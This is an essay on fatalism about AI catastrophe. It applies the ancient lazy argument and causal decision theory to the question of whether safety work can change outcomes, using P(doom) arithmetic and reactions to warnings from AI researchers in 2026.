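# Fatalism about AI catastrophe, and how to judge where effort changes the outcome

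## Fatalism, pessimism and what a forecast of doom says

Fatalism about artificial intelligence is the view that the outcome of AI development will be the same whatever anyone does. People usually have a catastrophe in mind, either human extinction or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. Researchers, companies and governments are trying to prevent this, and much of their effort goes into alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

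The inference comes in three forms. Some people think humanity is doomed and conclude that the work can't help. Others think humanity will be fine and conclude that the work isn't needed. A third group has no firm view about doom but thinks the technology will follow a fixed course, so there is no point in trying to choose a different one. In each case, people draw a conclusion about what effort can do from a claim about what will happen. Ancient philosophers knew this step as the lazy argument.

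A forecast of doom implies that effort is useless only if the outcome would be the same without the effort, a premise people seldom state. "We are doomed" can mean that disaster will come if we continue as we are, or that it will come whatever we do. Only the second meaning makes work useless. "We will be fine" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that enough people will do the work or that humanity would be fine even if nobody did.

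### A patient with a 90% fatal illness

Suppose an illness kills 90% of the people who catch it. A treatment exists, and 82% of treated patients survive, against 2% of untreated ones. The death rate is high because only one patient in ten takes the treatment. A woman has just learned that she has the illness.

A doctor who does not yet know whether a patient will accept treatment puts the patient's chance of dying at 90%. The forecast is pessimistic, because it puts a high probability on a bad outcome, and it is correct on the doctor's evidence. But it doesn't show whether action can change the outcome. In this case, treatment would greatly improve the patient's chance of surviving.

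Fatalism would be the belief that she will die whether or not she takes the treatment. The survival figures show that this belief is false. The death rate alone could not show that, because it combines treated and untreated patients, and fatalism is a claim about how their outcomes compare.

Determinism is the view that every event, including each human choice, follows from earlier causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* puts it this way: given how things are at one time, "the way things go thereafter is fixed as a matter of natural law". If that is true, earlier causes have already settled whether the woman will take the pills. But the pills still affect what happens next, and a determinist expects treated patients to outlive untreated ones as much as anybody does. In the encyclopedia's account, the fatalist's guarantee comes instead from the will of the gods,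 their foreknowledge, or some purpose built into the universe. Either doctrine could be true without the other. *Causal Determinism* grants that determinism makes every future event "already destined" in a looser sense, but that sense applies to her taking the pills as much as to her dying, so it gives her no reason to skip them.

An outcome can be predictable and still depend on what people do. A friend who knows that the woman distrusts doctors might predict her death with near certainty, and might well be right. But this prediction isn't fatalistic, because it rests on her refusing a treatment that would probably save her.

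The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* notes that in ordinary speech the word means an attitude of resignation, while philosophers usually mean a stronger thesis, that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. If that thesis is true, the woman cannot take the pills if she is not going to. Fatalists about AI mostly accept that people can act but deny that their actions matter. One argument for the philosophers' thesis does appear in talk of doom, though. It says that if it is already true that she will die this year, nobody can prevent it, because nobody can make a true statement false. The entry answers with the example of John, who shaved one morning. To have had the power to make "John shaved" false, he needed only the power not to shave. If he had used that power, the statement would have been false all along. Likewise, if the woman takes the treatment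 and lives, "she will die this year" was never true.

If the patient has two illnesses, each of which would kill her by itself, her death is overdetermined, meaning that it has several sufficient causes and removing one does not prevent it. She survives only if both illnesses are cured. Of these ideas, overdetermination is the one that can actually make a sensible act futile, and much despair about AI looks like a belief that catastrophe is overdetermined. If five companies could each build the same dangerous system, restraint by one may change nothing by itself. But it could still matter if the other four also held back, just as curing the first illness saves the patient once the second is treated.

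### P(doom) and the difference an act makes

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published figures range from less than 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to more than 95%, given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People also estimate different things. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if someone builds artificial superintelligence. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 50% probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for outright extinction.

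Suppose that everyone agreed on the event and the date. P(doom) would still be a forecast, and a forecast of what will happen already averages over what people will do. Pick any act that people might or might not carry out. Let *q* be the chance that they do, *P*₁ the probability of doom if they do, and *P*₀ the probability if they do not. Then

P(doom) = *q* × *P*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *P*₀.

For the patient, with death in place of doom, this is 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 98% = 90%. The treatment lowers her risk of death by *P*₀ − *P*₁, which is 80 percentage points. This difference is what matters for her decision, and nobody can calculate it from the 90% alone.

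The same goes for AI. In an example with invented figures, four people are considering a law that would require AI companies to pass outside safety tests before training larger models.

| | Chance that the law passes | Doom if it passes | Doom if it fails | P(doom) | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 19% | 21% | 20% | 2 points |
| Ben | 50% | 89% | 91% | 90% | 2 points |
| Carla | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | none |
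| Dev | 10% | 18% | 98% | 90% | 80 points |

Ana and Ben could disagree about P(doom) and still agree about how much the law would help. Ben and Carla have the same P(doom), but only Carla is a fatalist about the law. Dev shares their P(doom) and thinks the law would help humanity as much as the treatment helps the patient. He is pessimistic because he doubts that it will pass.

P(doom) does limit the difference. Because probabilities must lie between zero and 100%, the formula implies that *P*₀ − *P*₁ cannot exceed either (1 − P(doom)) / *q* or P(doom) / (1 − *q*). For Ben the limit is 10% divided by 50%, or 20 points. For Dev it is 100 points. So a pessimist should expect little from measures that will probably happen anyway, because the forecast already includes most of their benefit. Unlikely measures could still make a large difference. A P(doom) of 99% is consistent with an act that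 would certainly prevent the catastrophe, provided the forecaster gives people only a 1% chance of carrying it out.

If P(doom) is exactly 100%, the ceiling is zero for every act with any chance of happening, and the fatalist's inference is valid. The inference is also valid at exactly 0%, for every act that people might fail to carry out. But arguing for fatalism from a P(doom) of 100% is circular, because a person is entitled to that figure only if they are already sure that nothing people might do would avert the disaster.

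People deciding about their own work can also reason in a circle. A researcher who forecasts doom partly because she expects that she and others like her will do nothing cannot then use the forecast as her reason for doing nothing.

*P*₁ and *P*₀ have to describe what the act itself causes, and they are hard to estimate. If younger and stronger patients are the ones who seek treatment, the survival records make the pills look more effective than they are. A country that passes a strict AI law is probably more careful in other ways too, so some of its lower risk would have existed without the law. Dev's 80 points might shrink a lot if we accounted for such differences.

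People weigh a change in probability against the drawbacks of bringing it about by using expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose recovery from another illness would give a patient 30 more years of life, and a drug raises the chance of recovery by two percentage points. A patient whose chance rises from 10% to 12% goes from 3.0 to 3.6 expected years of life, and one whose chance rises from 80% to 82% goes from 24.0 to 24.6. Both gain 0.6 of a year. If the side effects are as bad for each of them as losing three months of life, the drug is worth taking in both cases, and the patient with the poor prognosis has as much reason to take it as the other.

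### The warnings of September 2026 and the replies

These distinctions reached a large audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, who had previously worked at its rival OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger rated the danger from current models as low (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

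Neither man was a fatalist. Coxon held that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, which implies that such acts would change the odds. Hubinger stayed in his job and said that Anthropic was trying its best. They disagreed about which acts help. Stanciuc describes people inside the companies as trapped, because they believe that the risk is real but also that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. This is a claim of overdetermination, in the sense used for the patient, but it applies only to one company holding back alone. Companies might still change the outcome by holding back together.

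The public had become pessimistic as well. In a Blue Rose Research poll dated September 9, 64% of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026) cites the figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, and notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a think tank has accused it of using leading questions in its AI polling. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only pessimism, and some of these respondents may be fatalists while others may want legislation.

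Franzen, a technology journalist, expects humanity to survive because an AI powerful enough to threaten the species would also be intelligent enough to value it, and because people would have means of fighting back, including comparably powerful AI systems on their side. This optimism does not make safety work needless, since somebody has to build those friendly systems and get their alignment right, and Franzen himself sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and industry cooperation on AI safety. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) leaves less room for doubt, writing in *The death of humanity* that this death "is not coming". If survival were completely certain, safety work would be needless, but anyone who claims that certainty has to explain why no human failure could change the outcome.

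In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, the climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) argues that admitting a crisis is real and then calling it unavoidable is bleaker than denying it. She counts AI takeover and climate breakdown among crises that are "eminently avoidable if we simply make different choices", and adds that people who call an outcome inevitable often have an interest in making it so. This is a fair reply to fatalism about humanity as a whole. It helps an individual less, because "we" do not choose as one person. Someone can believe that humanity could avoid a disaster and still doubt that their own vote or career would matter.

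Siegler (2026) argued instead, in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, that nobody knows what will happen, neither the people who proclaim the end nor sceptics such as LeCun. This is a good objection to certainty but not to fatalism, because not knowing an outcome does not give anyone influence over it. For example, a gambler who does not know where the roulette ball will land still cannot steer it.

People who believe the course of AI is fixed often believe this about only part of it. According to *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. On this view, the arrival of superintelligence is fixed, but its safety depends heavily on who is in charge. Someone can consistently be a fatalist about its arrival and not its safety, but then the inevitability of its arrival doesn't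 show that choices make no difference.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). In the same essay, he recalls people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster, and calls this fundamentally the wrong way to look at it. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

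As the dice image shows, a fatalist need not be certain of the outcome. If disaster had a 25% chance whatever anyone did, *P*₁ would equal *P*₀ and safety work would be as pointless as under certain doom. Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25% in September 2025, but that is consistent with choices mattering, since his figure can be an average over careful and careless ones. His further claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is weaker. It is a claim about *P*₁ by the head of a company whose strategy depends on it, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence counts against it. A reader can reject the dice image and still suspect that the choices now available would make a difference of two percentage points, as Ana and Ben think their law would, rather than eighty.

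## The ancient lazy argument and the replies to it

The lazy argument, *argos logos* in Greek, is about a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor. The earliest full statement that survives is in Cicero's *De Fato*, a dialogue about fate that the Roman statesman wrote in 44 BC and Harris Rackham translated in 1942. Almost the same version appears in Origen's *Against Celsus*, a defence of Christianity from the third century AD. It runs as follows:

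1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover, or it is fated that you will not.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, explains that premise 1 implies the doctor isn't necessary for recovery, and premise 2 implies the doctor isn't sufficient. The conclusion therefore in effect denies that recovery depends on the call, in the sense that you would recover if you called and would not if you didn't.

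The philosophers who used this argument did so to attack the Stoics, not to recommend inaction. The Stoics held that fate, an unbroken sequence of causes, brings about everything that happens. The critics replied that if this were so, nobody would have a reason to do anything. Since people plainly do have reasons to act, they concluded that the Stoic doctrine must be false. Cicero remarks that anyone who obeyed the argument would live "a life of absolute inaction", and he expected his readers to find this absurd. Someone who believes AI catastrophe is inevitable and infers that there is no reason to act accepts the conclusion that the critics thought nobody could accept.

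Cicero also noticed that the argument works without fate. We can replace "it is fated that you will recover" with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover", and the rest of the argument stays the same. This version matters more today, since hardly anyone who despairs about AI believes in Stoic providence. Buller (1995), in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, identifies Cicero's idle argument with what philosophers have sometimes called the "standard" argument for fatalism. Buller observes that it never attracted as much criticism as an argument Richard Taylor published in 1962, but it has lasted far longer, and philosophers were still working on it in the 1990s. Its simplest form, which assumes neither gods nor causes, is that you will either recover or not, so a doctor is either unnecessary or no help.

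The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* describes how much some ancient philosophers gave up to avoid conclusions like this. On the usual reading of Aristotle, "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today if the battle might or might not happen. Epicurus agreed and also rejected determinism, adding a small random swerve to the motion of atoms. Carneades, a sceptic of the second century BC, accepted that statements about the future can be true in advance but denied that earlier causes settle what people choose.

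Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, accepted that every event has causes that make it happen, and that it is already true either that the patient will recover or that she won't. He denied only that calling the doctor is therefore pointless.

### Simple and co-fated events

In Cicero's report, Chrysippus distinguishes simple events from complex ones. His example of a simple event is that Socrates will die on a certain day, which is fixed whatever Socrates does. His example of a complex event is that Laius will have a son, Oedipus. Nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because it is fated both that Laius will sleep with his wife and that she will bear his son. Chrysippus called such events co-fated.

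Chrysippus gave a second example, about the wrestler Milo. If we hear that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it is a mistake to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, since nobody can wrestle alone. Chrysippus thought the lazy argument contains the same mistake about the patient, because "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering".

So he rejects premises 1 and 2. "You will recover" is a claim about what will happen. "You will recover whether or not you call a doctor" is also a claim about what would happen if you acted differently, and that doesn't follow from the first claim. If the patient will recover because she will call a doctor, then it is true that she will recover but false that she would recover without calling one.

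The argument looks sound because "fated" can mean two things, but neither meaning supports all three premises. If it means only that something is going to happen, premise 3 is true, but premises 1 and 2 have no support. If it means that something would happen whatever you did, premises 1 and 2 are true by definition, but premise 3 leaves out the case that matters, in which the outcome depends on the doctor.

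A logician could try to rescue premise 1 by reading "if" in its weakest sense. On that reading, "if you don't call a doctor, you will recover" rules out only the case where you don't call and don't recover. It is therefore true of everyone who recovers, including a patient whom only the doctor could have saved. Premise 1 is then true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

Origen answers with a parody. If it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you have intercourse with a woman, and if it is decreed that you will have none, you will have none either way. One or the other is decreed, so intercourse is in vain. Nobody believes that conclusion, and the parody has the same form as the argument about the doctor, so that form can't be valid.

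The parody and the story of Milo are easier cases than a patient's recovery, though. A man could not father a child without intercourse or wrestle without an opponent, but people often get well without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have had a broader claim in mind, that a particular recovery is fated together with whatever causes it requires, even if other people recover from the same disease in other ways. This reading makes the reply more plausible but also more modest. If this patient would have got well by herself, the doctor's visit was not one of the causes her recovery required. Chrysippus has shown only that her recovery might depend on the doctor even though it is fated.

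### The coat, the boxer and the falling house

More of Chrysippus's examples survive in the *Preparation for the Gospel* by Eusebius, a fourth-century Christian bishop, who quotes a hostile account by the philosopher Diogenianus. Chrysippus said that a coat's survival is fated together with someone's taking care of it, and a man's escape from his enemies together with his running away. He also imagined someone predicting that the boxer Hegesarchus would leave a match without taking a single blow. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down because of this prediction, since the forecaster based it on how well he guards himself.

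The boxer's case differs from Milo's because Hegesarchus could fight with his guard down. The forecast is right only because he will keep it up, and if he relaxed because of the forecast, he would remove the reason to believe it.

Diogenianus rejected this reply because he thought that what depends on us and what happens by fate are opposites, like sweet and bitter. On his view, if the coat survives because I look after it, then I control whether it survives, and fate doesn't. But he uses "fate" only for things that happen whether we want them to or not, and Chrysippus did not use the word that way. Even if we accept Diogenianus's definition, it follows only that the coat's survival isn't fated, which gives no one a reason to neglect the coat.

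Scholars disagree about which objection Chrysippus was answering here. Susanne Bobzien, a historian of Stoic philosophy, treats the passage as another report of his reply to the lazy argument. Ferreira thinks it answers a related complaint, that nobody deserves praise or blame if everything is fated. He points out that a boxer can earn praise for keeping up his guard, whereas Milo earns none for having an opponent. On either reading, the outcome comes about if the person acts and not otherwise.

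Origen also discussed predictions in his reply to Celsus, who had argued that since Jesus foretold his betrayal as a god, the betrayal had to happen, which made Jesus responsible for it. Origen argued that foretelling an event does not cause it. He also quoted the oracle that Laius received before Oedipus was born, which told him not to have children because any son would murder him. He reasoned that an oracle would not have told Laius to do something impossible, so Laius must have been able to remain childless. Some prophecies of disaster are conditional warnings, and the sensible response is to avoid meeting the condition.

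Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took up the argument in the preface to his *Theodicy* of 1710, calling it "lazy reason". Like Chrysippus, he replied that if the event is written beforehand, so is the cause that will bring it about. He also observed, in a passage excerpted in Dallas Baptist University's *Leibniz's Theodicy*, that people turn to lazy reason when the harm is distant and uncertain and the remedy is unpleasant, but nobody waits for fate in a house that is about to collapse or walks on towards a precipice. When advised to eat better for their health, people answer that their days are numbered, yet they try the most absurd cures once they fall ill. Leibniz says that if the argument were valid, it would also hold in easy cases, and people should stay in the collapsing house.

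Much of this fits AI, since many people consider the danger remote and most of the proposed remedies are costly. But it isn't always a fault to resign oneself to some dangers and not others. A person can reasonably run from a falling house yet accept that they will die of old age, because running may save them from the house, while nothing yet stops aging. Leibniz's criticism applies to people who excuse inaction by saying that everything is inevitable, not to someone who gives up on a particular outcome after finding out that nothing affects it.

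### Alexander on deliberation and risk

Around AD 200 the Aristotelian philosopher Alexander of Aphrodisias wrote his own book on fate, also against the Stoics. It contains several versions of the lazy argument. Hildebrandt examines three and thinks that two fail and one succeeds.

One of the failures is about deliberation. Alexander argued that if earlier causes settle what we will do, then after deliberating we must do just what we would have done without deliberating, so we gain nothing by it. Chrysippus's reply doesn't seem to answer this. The doctor's visit may affect the recovery, but if the patient's choice is itself fated, she seems to have no reason to think about whether to call.

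Chrysippus can answer as before, since deliberation is one of the causes of the choice. A woman who calls a doctor after looking at the survival figures might not have called otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who accepts a job after thinking the offer over. He might not have accepted without thinking it over, just as a patient who recovers after treatment might not have recovered without it.

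Tad Brennan, a modern scholar of the Stoics, objects that deliberation makes no sense unless the person has at least two options. In Hildebrandt's reconstruction, a Stoic would reply that the woman does have two, because nothing except her own nature stops her from taking either. Philosophers still dispute whether this is enough for free choice. The dispute has little bearing on AI, since a person who says that safety research is hopeless rarely worries that they can't choose to do it.

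In the other failed version of the argument, Alexander predicts that believers in fate will give up everything that takes toil and settle for easy pleasures. Chrysippus's reply about causes shows them that toil can have results, but they might still say that nobody can blame them for their idleness, since fate made them idle. Chrysippus answered that someone who pushes a cylinder down a slope starts it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, circumstances prompt people to act, but their own characters determine how they respond, so the act is theirs. Critics object that earlier causes formed their characters too. This dispute is about blame, and a treatment would help a patient just as much whether or not he was to blame for refusing it.

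In the version that Hildebrandt defends, Alexander argues that if we can't find out whether Stoic determinism is true, it is safer not to believe it. If it is true and we reject it, we are wrong only in words, because we still do what we were always going to do. If it is false and we accept it, we may neglect things that we could and should have done.

Chrysippus's reply does not answer this argument, because Alexander no longer has to claim that action is pointless if determinism is true, only that believing in determinism could make ordinary people lazy. Hildebrandt doubts that many would conclude outright that their actions make no difference. But some might come to feel that their choices are not really their own. Others might give up because they can't tell which of their actions matter, a worry she takes from Brennan. A child drowning in a pond may die unless you jump in, or someone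 else may rescue it, or it may catch hold of a log. Brennan argues that if the outcome is already settled, jumping in can't make the child more likely to survive.

She adds that the danger would exist even if determinism were true, since the child still dies if its rescuer stayed on the sofa because of a correct theory. No Stoic answer to Alexander's argument survives. Hildebrandt suggests the Stoics might have answered that people have a natural drive to act well, or that the benefits of believing in fate outweigh the risk.

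Brennan's worry seems weaker than she acknowledges. The patient from the earlier example can't tell whether she is one of the few who would survive untreated or one of those who would die even with treatment, but she doesn't need to know this to decide. Even if her fate is settled, she doesn't know what it is, so the survival figures for treated and untreated patients are her best guide to what each choice would lead to.

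Alexander's argument is good within its limits, but it is about what to believe or teach for the sake of the consequences, and it gives no evidence that determinism is false. It also relies on a guess that people who accept determinism will do less. Hildebrandt supports this guess with reasons they might have for doing less rather than with observations of how they behave.

Alexander's comparison of the two mistakes carries over only partly to AI. He could treat wrongly rejecting determinism as almost harmless because, if determinism is true, our efforts were as fixed as everything else. Fatalists about AI usually think that the outcome is fixed but that people can choose how to spend their time. If they are right, a researcher who works on safety anyway loses years that she could have spent with her family or on curable diseases. A careful version of Alexander's comparison would have to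 weigh that loss against what the work might achieve, and consider how likely the fatalists are to be wrong.

### Catastrophe in place of the illness

Here is the same argument with AI catastrophe in place of the illness and safety work in place of the doctor:

1. If AI is going to cause a catastrophe, it will do so **whether or not anyone works on safety**.
2. If AI is not going to cause a catastrophe, it will not do so **whether or not anyone works on safety**.
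3. Either AI is going to cause a catastrophe, or it is not.
4. So there is no point in working on safety.

Premise 3 is true if we define "catastrophe" clearly enough. The bolded phrase is the faulty step, because it doesn't follow from the words before it in either premise. In Chrysippus's terms, catastrophe may be co-fated with neglect of safety work, and survival with effort on it.

People rarely state the whole argument. A pessimist who has given up relies on premise 1, and an optimist who sees no need for the work relies on premise 2. The optimist is often in the position of Hegesarchus. Forecasters may expect humanity to survive because they expect researchers to find the dangerous flaws in time and governments to act on the warnings. Researchers who stopped work because of such a forecast would remove one of the reasons for it, as Hegesarchus would by dropping his guard.

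More confidence doesn't repair the step. Suppose a perfectly reliable oracle announced that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2040. Everyone would then know that whatever people are going to do about it will fail or come too late. They still would not know whether some other course, which nobody is going to take, would have prevented it. (An announcement like this would put people in a very odd position, since they would be deciding what to do while already knowing how it turns out. No actual forecaster of AI is in a position to make one.)

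The lazy argument is appealing partly because it looks like reasoning by dominance. According to the argument, the future holds one of two cases, and effort is useless in each. One act dominates another if it has a better result in every state of the world considered. Reasoning by dominance is often sound, but it requires that the act has no influence on which state is the real one.

### Outcomes that would occur whatever anyone did

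Chrysippus counted only some events as co-fated and called the others simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberating and acting would be pointless for simple events. For example, Socrates was mortal, and no decision of his could have let him live forever.

Cicero's example is stranger, however, because Socrates is fated to die on a particular day, and it is hard to see how the date could be independent of everything he did. Among the main suggestions Ferreira sets out is David Sedley's, which connects the example with the dream Socrates had in prison, foretelling the day of his death. If Socrates had escaped instead of drinking the hemlock, the guards might have caught him again, or he might have fallen ill on the road, and he would have died on the same day anyway. His death is overdetermined, meaning that several routes lead to it, as when a patient has two fatal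 illnesses.

Bobzien objects that on this reading nobody could tell a simple event from a co-fated one. A sick man could always say that perhaps his death is simply fated, and not call a doctor. She suspects that Chrysippus's original example was "Socrates will die", and that Cicero or his source changed it. She may be right about the text, but the difficulty she describes is real whatever Chrysippus wrote, because some outcomes do have several sufficient causes. To learn whether his death is one of them, the man has to find out what is wrong with him and what the available treatments do, rather than think about fate.

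Ferreira proposes instead that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events, which may be more or less precise. A general description such as "Socrates will die" is compatible with almost anything he might do beforehand, but a more exact one, giving the manner and causes of his death, is not. This distinction is helpful for thinking about claims that the course of AI is fixed. It could be true that somebody will build AI systems far more capable than people, whatever any one government does. Even then, it could still be open whether this happens in five years or fifty, and whether anyone tests the systems first. Showing that the general outcome is inevitable does not show anything about these details, and whether people survive may depend on them.

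Hippolytus says that Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, and Chrysippus compared people to a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog can trot along or be dragged, but it goes where the cart goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Chrysippus meant that some things will happen whatever we decide, since this would conflict with his reply to the lazy argument. That reading does fairly describe what many people believe about AI, but even then the dog has a reason to prefer trotting to being dragged.

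Whether humanity is tied to such a cart is a question of fact. People who say that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, or that some safeguard must eventually fail, are at least making factual claims to support the view that catastrophe will come whether or not we try to prevent it. Chrysippus's reply can't refute those claims. For a disease, we could test such a claim by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. We can't compare civilisations that built advanced AI carefully with ones that built it carelessly, so the evidence has to come from how companies and states compete and how the systems fail.

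## Why reasoning "either way" fails when the outcome depends on the act

One version of the lazy argument contains no claim about what would happen if someone acted differently, so Chrysippus's reply doesn't quite answer it. Suppose a researcher values humanity's survival at 100 and catastrophe at 0. Working on AI safety lowers either value by 1, because she would rather do something else.

| | Humanity survives | Catastrophe |
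|---|---|---|
| She works | 99 | −1 |
| She rests | 100 | 0 |

She does better by resting if humanity is going to survive, 100 against 99, and also if a catastrophe is coming, 0 against −1. One or the other will happen, so she should rest. This is reasoning by dominance, since rest has the better result in both columns, and both comparisons are correct.

But suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.30 if she works and 0.32 if she rests. Then the expected values are

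work: 0.70 × 99 + 0.30 × (−1) = 69

rest: 0.68 × 100 + 0.32 × 0 = 68.

So she should work, even though rest wins in both columns. Working costs her 1 whatever happens, but it also moves two percentage points of probability from catastrophe to survival, and each point is worth 1 to her. The dominance argument misses this benefit because it compares results only within a column. (Two points would be an enormous effect for one person. But the cost is enormous too on this scale, at a hundredth of the value of humanity's survival.)

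The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who makes this mistake about an exam. He thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives numbers for a similar case. Passing is worth 5 to the student if she had fun instead of studying and 1 if she studied, while failing is worth −2 if she had fun and −8 if she studied. Not studying is therefore better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and only a 20% chance if she doesn't, so the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6.

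Philosophers disagree about where the logic goes wrong. Michael Dummett gave a version of the lazy argument about taking precautions in an air raid. Robert Stalnaker answered that each half is a reasonable inference but not a valid one, and that the halves must be valid to be combined. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, objects that this diagnosis doesn't help with a smoker who says that smoking is better if he gets cancer and also better if he doesn't. Given the smoker's preferences, both claims are true, as they are for the researcher. Charlow treats such cases as apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that we can infer B from A and "if A, then B". That is a drastic step, but Charlow also gives a more familiar reason to distrust the argument, which is that getting cancer depends on smoking.

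### When dominance is a reliable guide

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, discusses this in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example, which *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes and discusses, is nuclear disarmament. By a pacifist's values, a country is better off without nuclear weapons whether war breaks out or peace lasts, so it seems the country should disarm, however much better off it would be in each case.

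Jeffrey replied that the argument needs an extra premise, that war is equally likely whether or not the country disarms. People who believe in deterrence deny this premise. They can agree that disarmament is better whether or not war comes and still keep the weapons, because they think disarming would make war more likely. An advocate of disarmament could answer that nuclear weapons also bring a risk of accidental war, which cancels the benefit of deterrence. That might be true, but it is a claim about the effects of weapons, and the original argument was supposed to work without such claims.

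So dominance reasoning is reliable only if the states do not depend on the act. If one kind of seed yields more than the others in both wet and dry years, a farmer can choose it without checking the forecast, because the choice of seed does not affect the rain. The researcher can't ignore the probability of catastrophe if her work affects it.

Even when the outcome depends on the act, the dominant act may still be the right one. If work lowered the probability of catastrophe only from 0.32 to 0.315, its expected value would be 67.5 and she should rest. With these values, working is the better choice only if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. A person who rests might therefore be right, but only on the basis of an estimate of what effort would achieve.

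### Sorting worlds by what effort would do

We can fix the table by choosing columns that her decision does not affect. These columns describe how humanity's survival depends on her work, rather than whether humanity survives.

| | Safe anyway (0.68) | Saved by effort (0.02) | Lost anyway (0.30) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works | 99 | 99 | −1 | 69 |
| She rests | 100 | 0 | 0 | 68 |

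In a world that is "saved by effort", humanity survives if and only if she works. She doesn't know which kind of world she is in and can't change it, so Jeffrey's condition holds. But rest no longer dominates, because work is better by 99 in the middle column. In the other two columns, the only difference is what she gives up by working.

The original table split the worlds in the middle column between its two outcomes. They fell under "humanity survives" if she worked and under "catastrophe" if she rested, so both of the fatalist's comparisons could be correct even though the advice was bad.

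A fatalist about her work gives the middle column a probability of zero. If that is right, rest does dominate and the advice to rest is sound, but the fatalist needs evidence that the probability is zero.

We can't sort the worlds from the figures 0.30 and 0.32 alone, because effort could also do harm. Safety research might make AI systems seem trustworthy and lead companies to deploy them too early. Suppose there is a 5% probability that she is in a world her effort would save, 3% that she is in one it would ruin, 65% that she is in one that is safe anyway, and 27% that she is in one that is lost anyway. The probability of catastrophe is still 0.30 if she works and 0.32 if she rests. Only the difference between the probabilities of the saved and ruined worlds affects the expected value, so the possibility of harm is a reason to find out which kind of effort is harmful, and it doesn't support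 the claim that effort makes no difference.

Philosophers developed the general method after they saw that ordinary conditional probabilities can mislead. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper propose that a person should ask what would happen if they performed each act. Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that their formula multiplies the value of each result by the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to work, humanity would survive". In the repaired table, that conditional is true in the first two columns, so its probability is 0.70. "If I were to rest, humanity would survive" is true only in the first column, so its probability is 0.68.

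This works well as long as there is a fact about what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that nobody tosses. There may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads or tails. The outcome of AI development might depend on luck in the same way, in which case there would be no fact about whether the researcher's work would have saved a given world.

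David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, an essay from 1981, avoided the problem by using dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how the outcomes a person cares about would depend on the acts available. If *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are the dependency hypotheses, the expected value of an act *A* is

EV(*A*) = P(*K*₁) × V(*K*₁ and *A*) + P(*K*₂) × V(*K*₂ and *A*) + …

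The columns of the repaired table are simplified dependency hypotheses. A hypothesis can also involve chances, such as a 30% chance of catastrophe if she works and 32% if she rests. She may be unsure which hypothesis is true. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her work would lower the risk by 20 percentage points and a 90% chance that it would do nothing, she should again expect a reduction of two points. So she can strongly doubt that her work would help without being a fatalist.

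### When one cause fixes both the outcome and the choice

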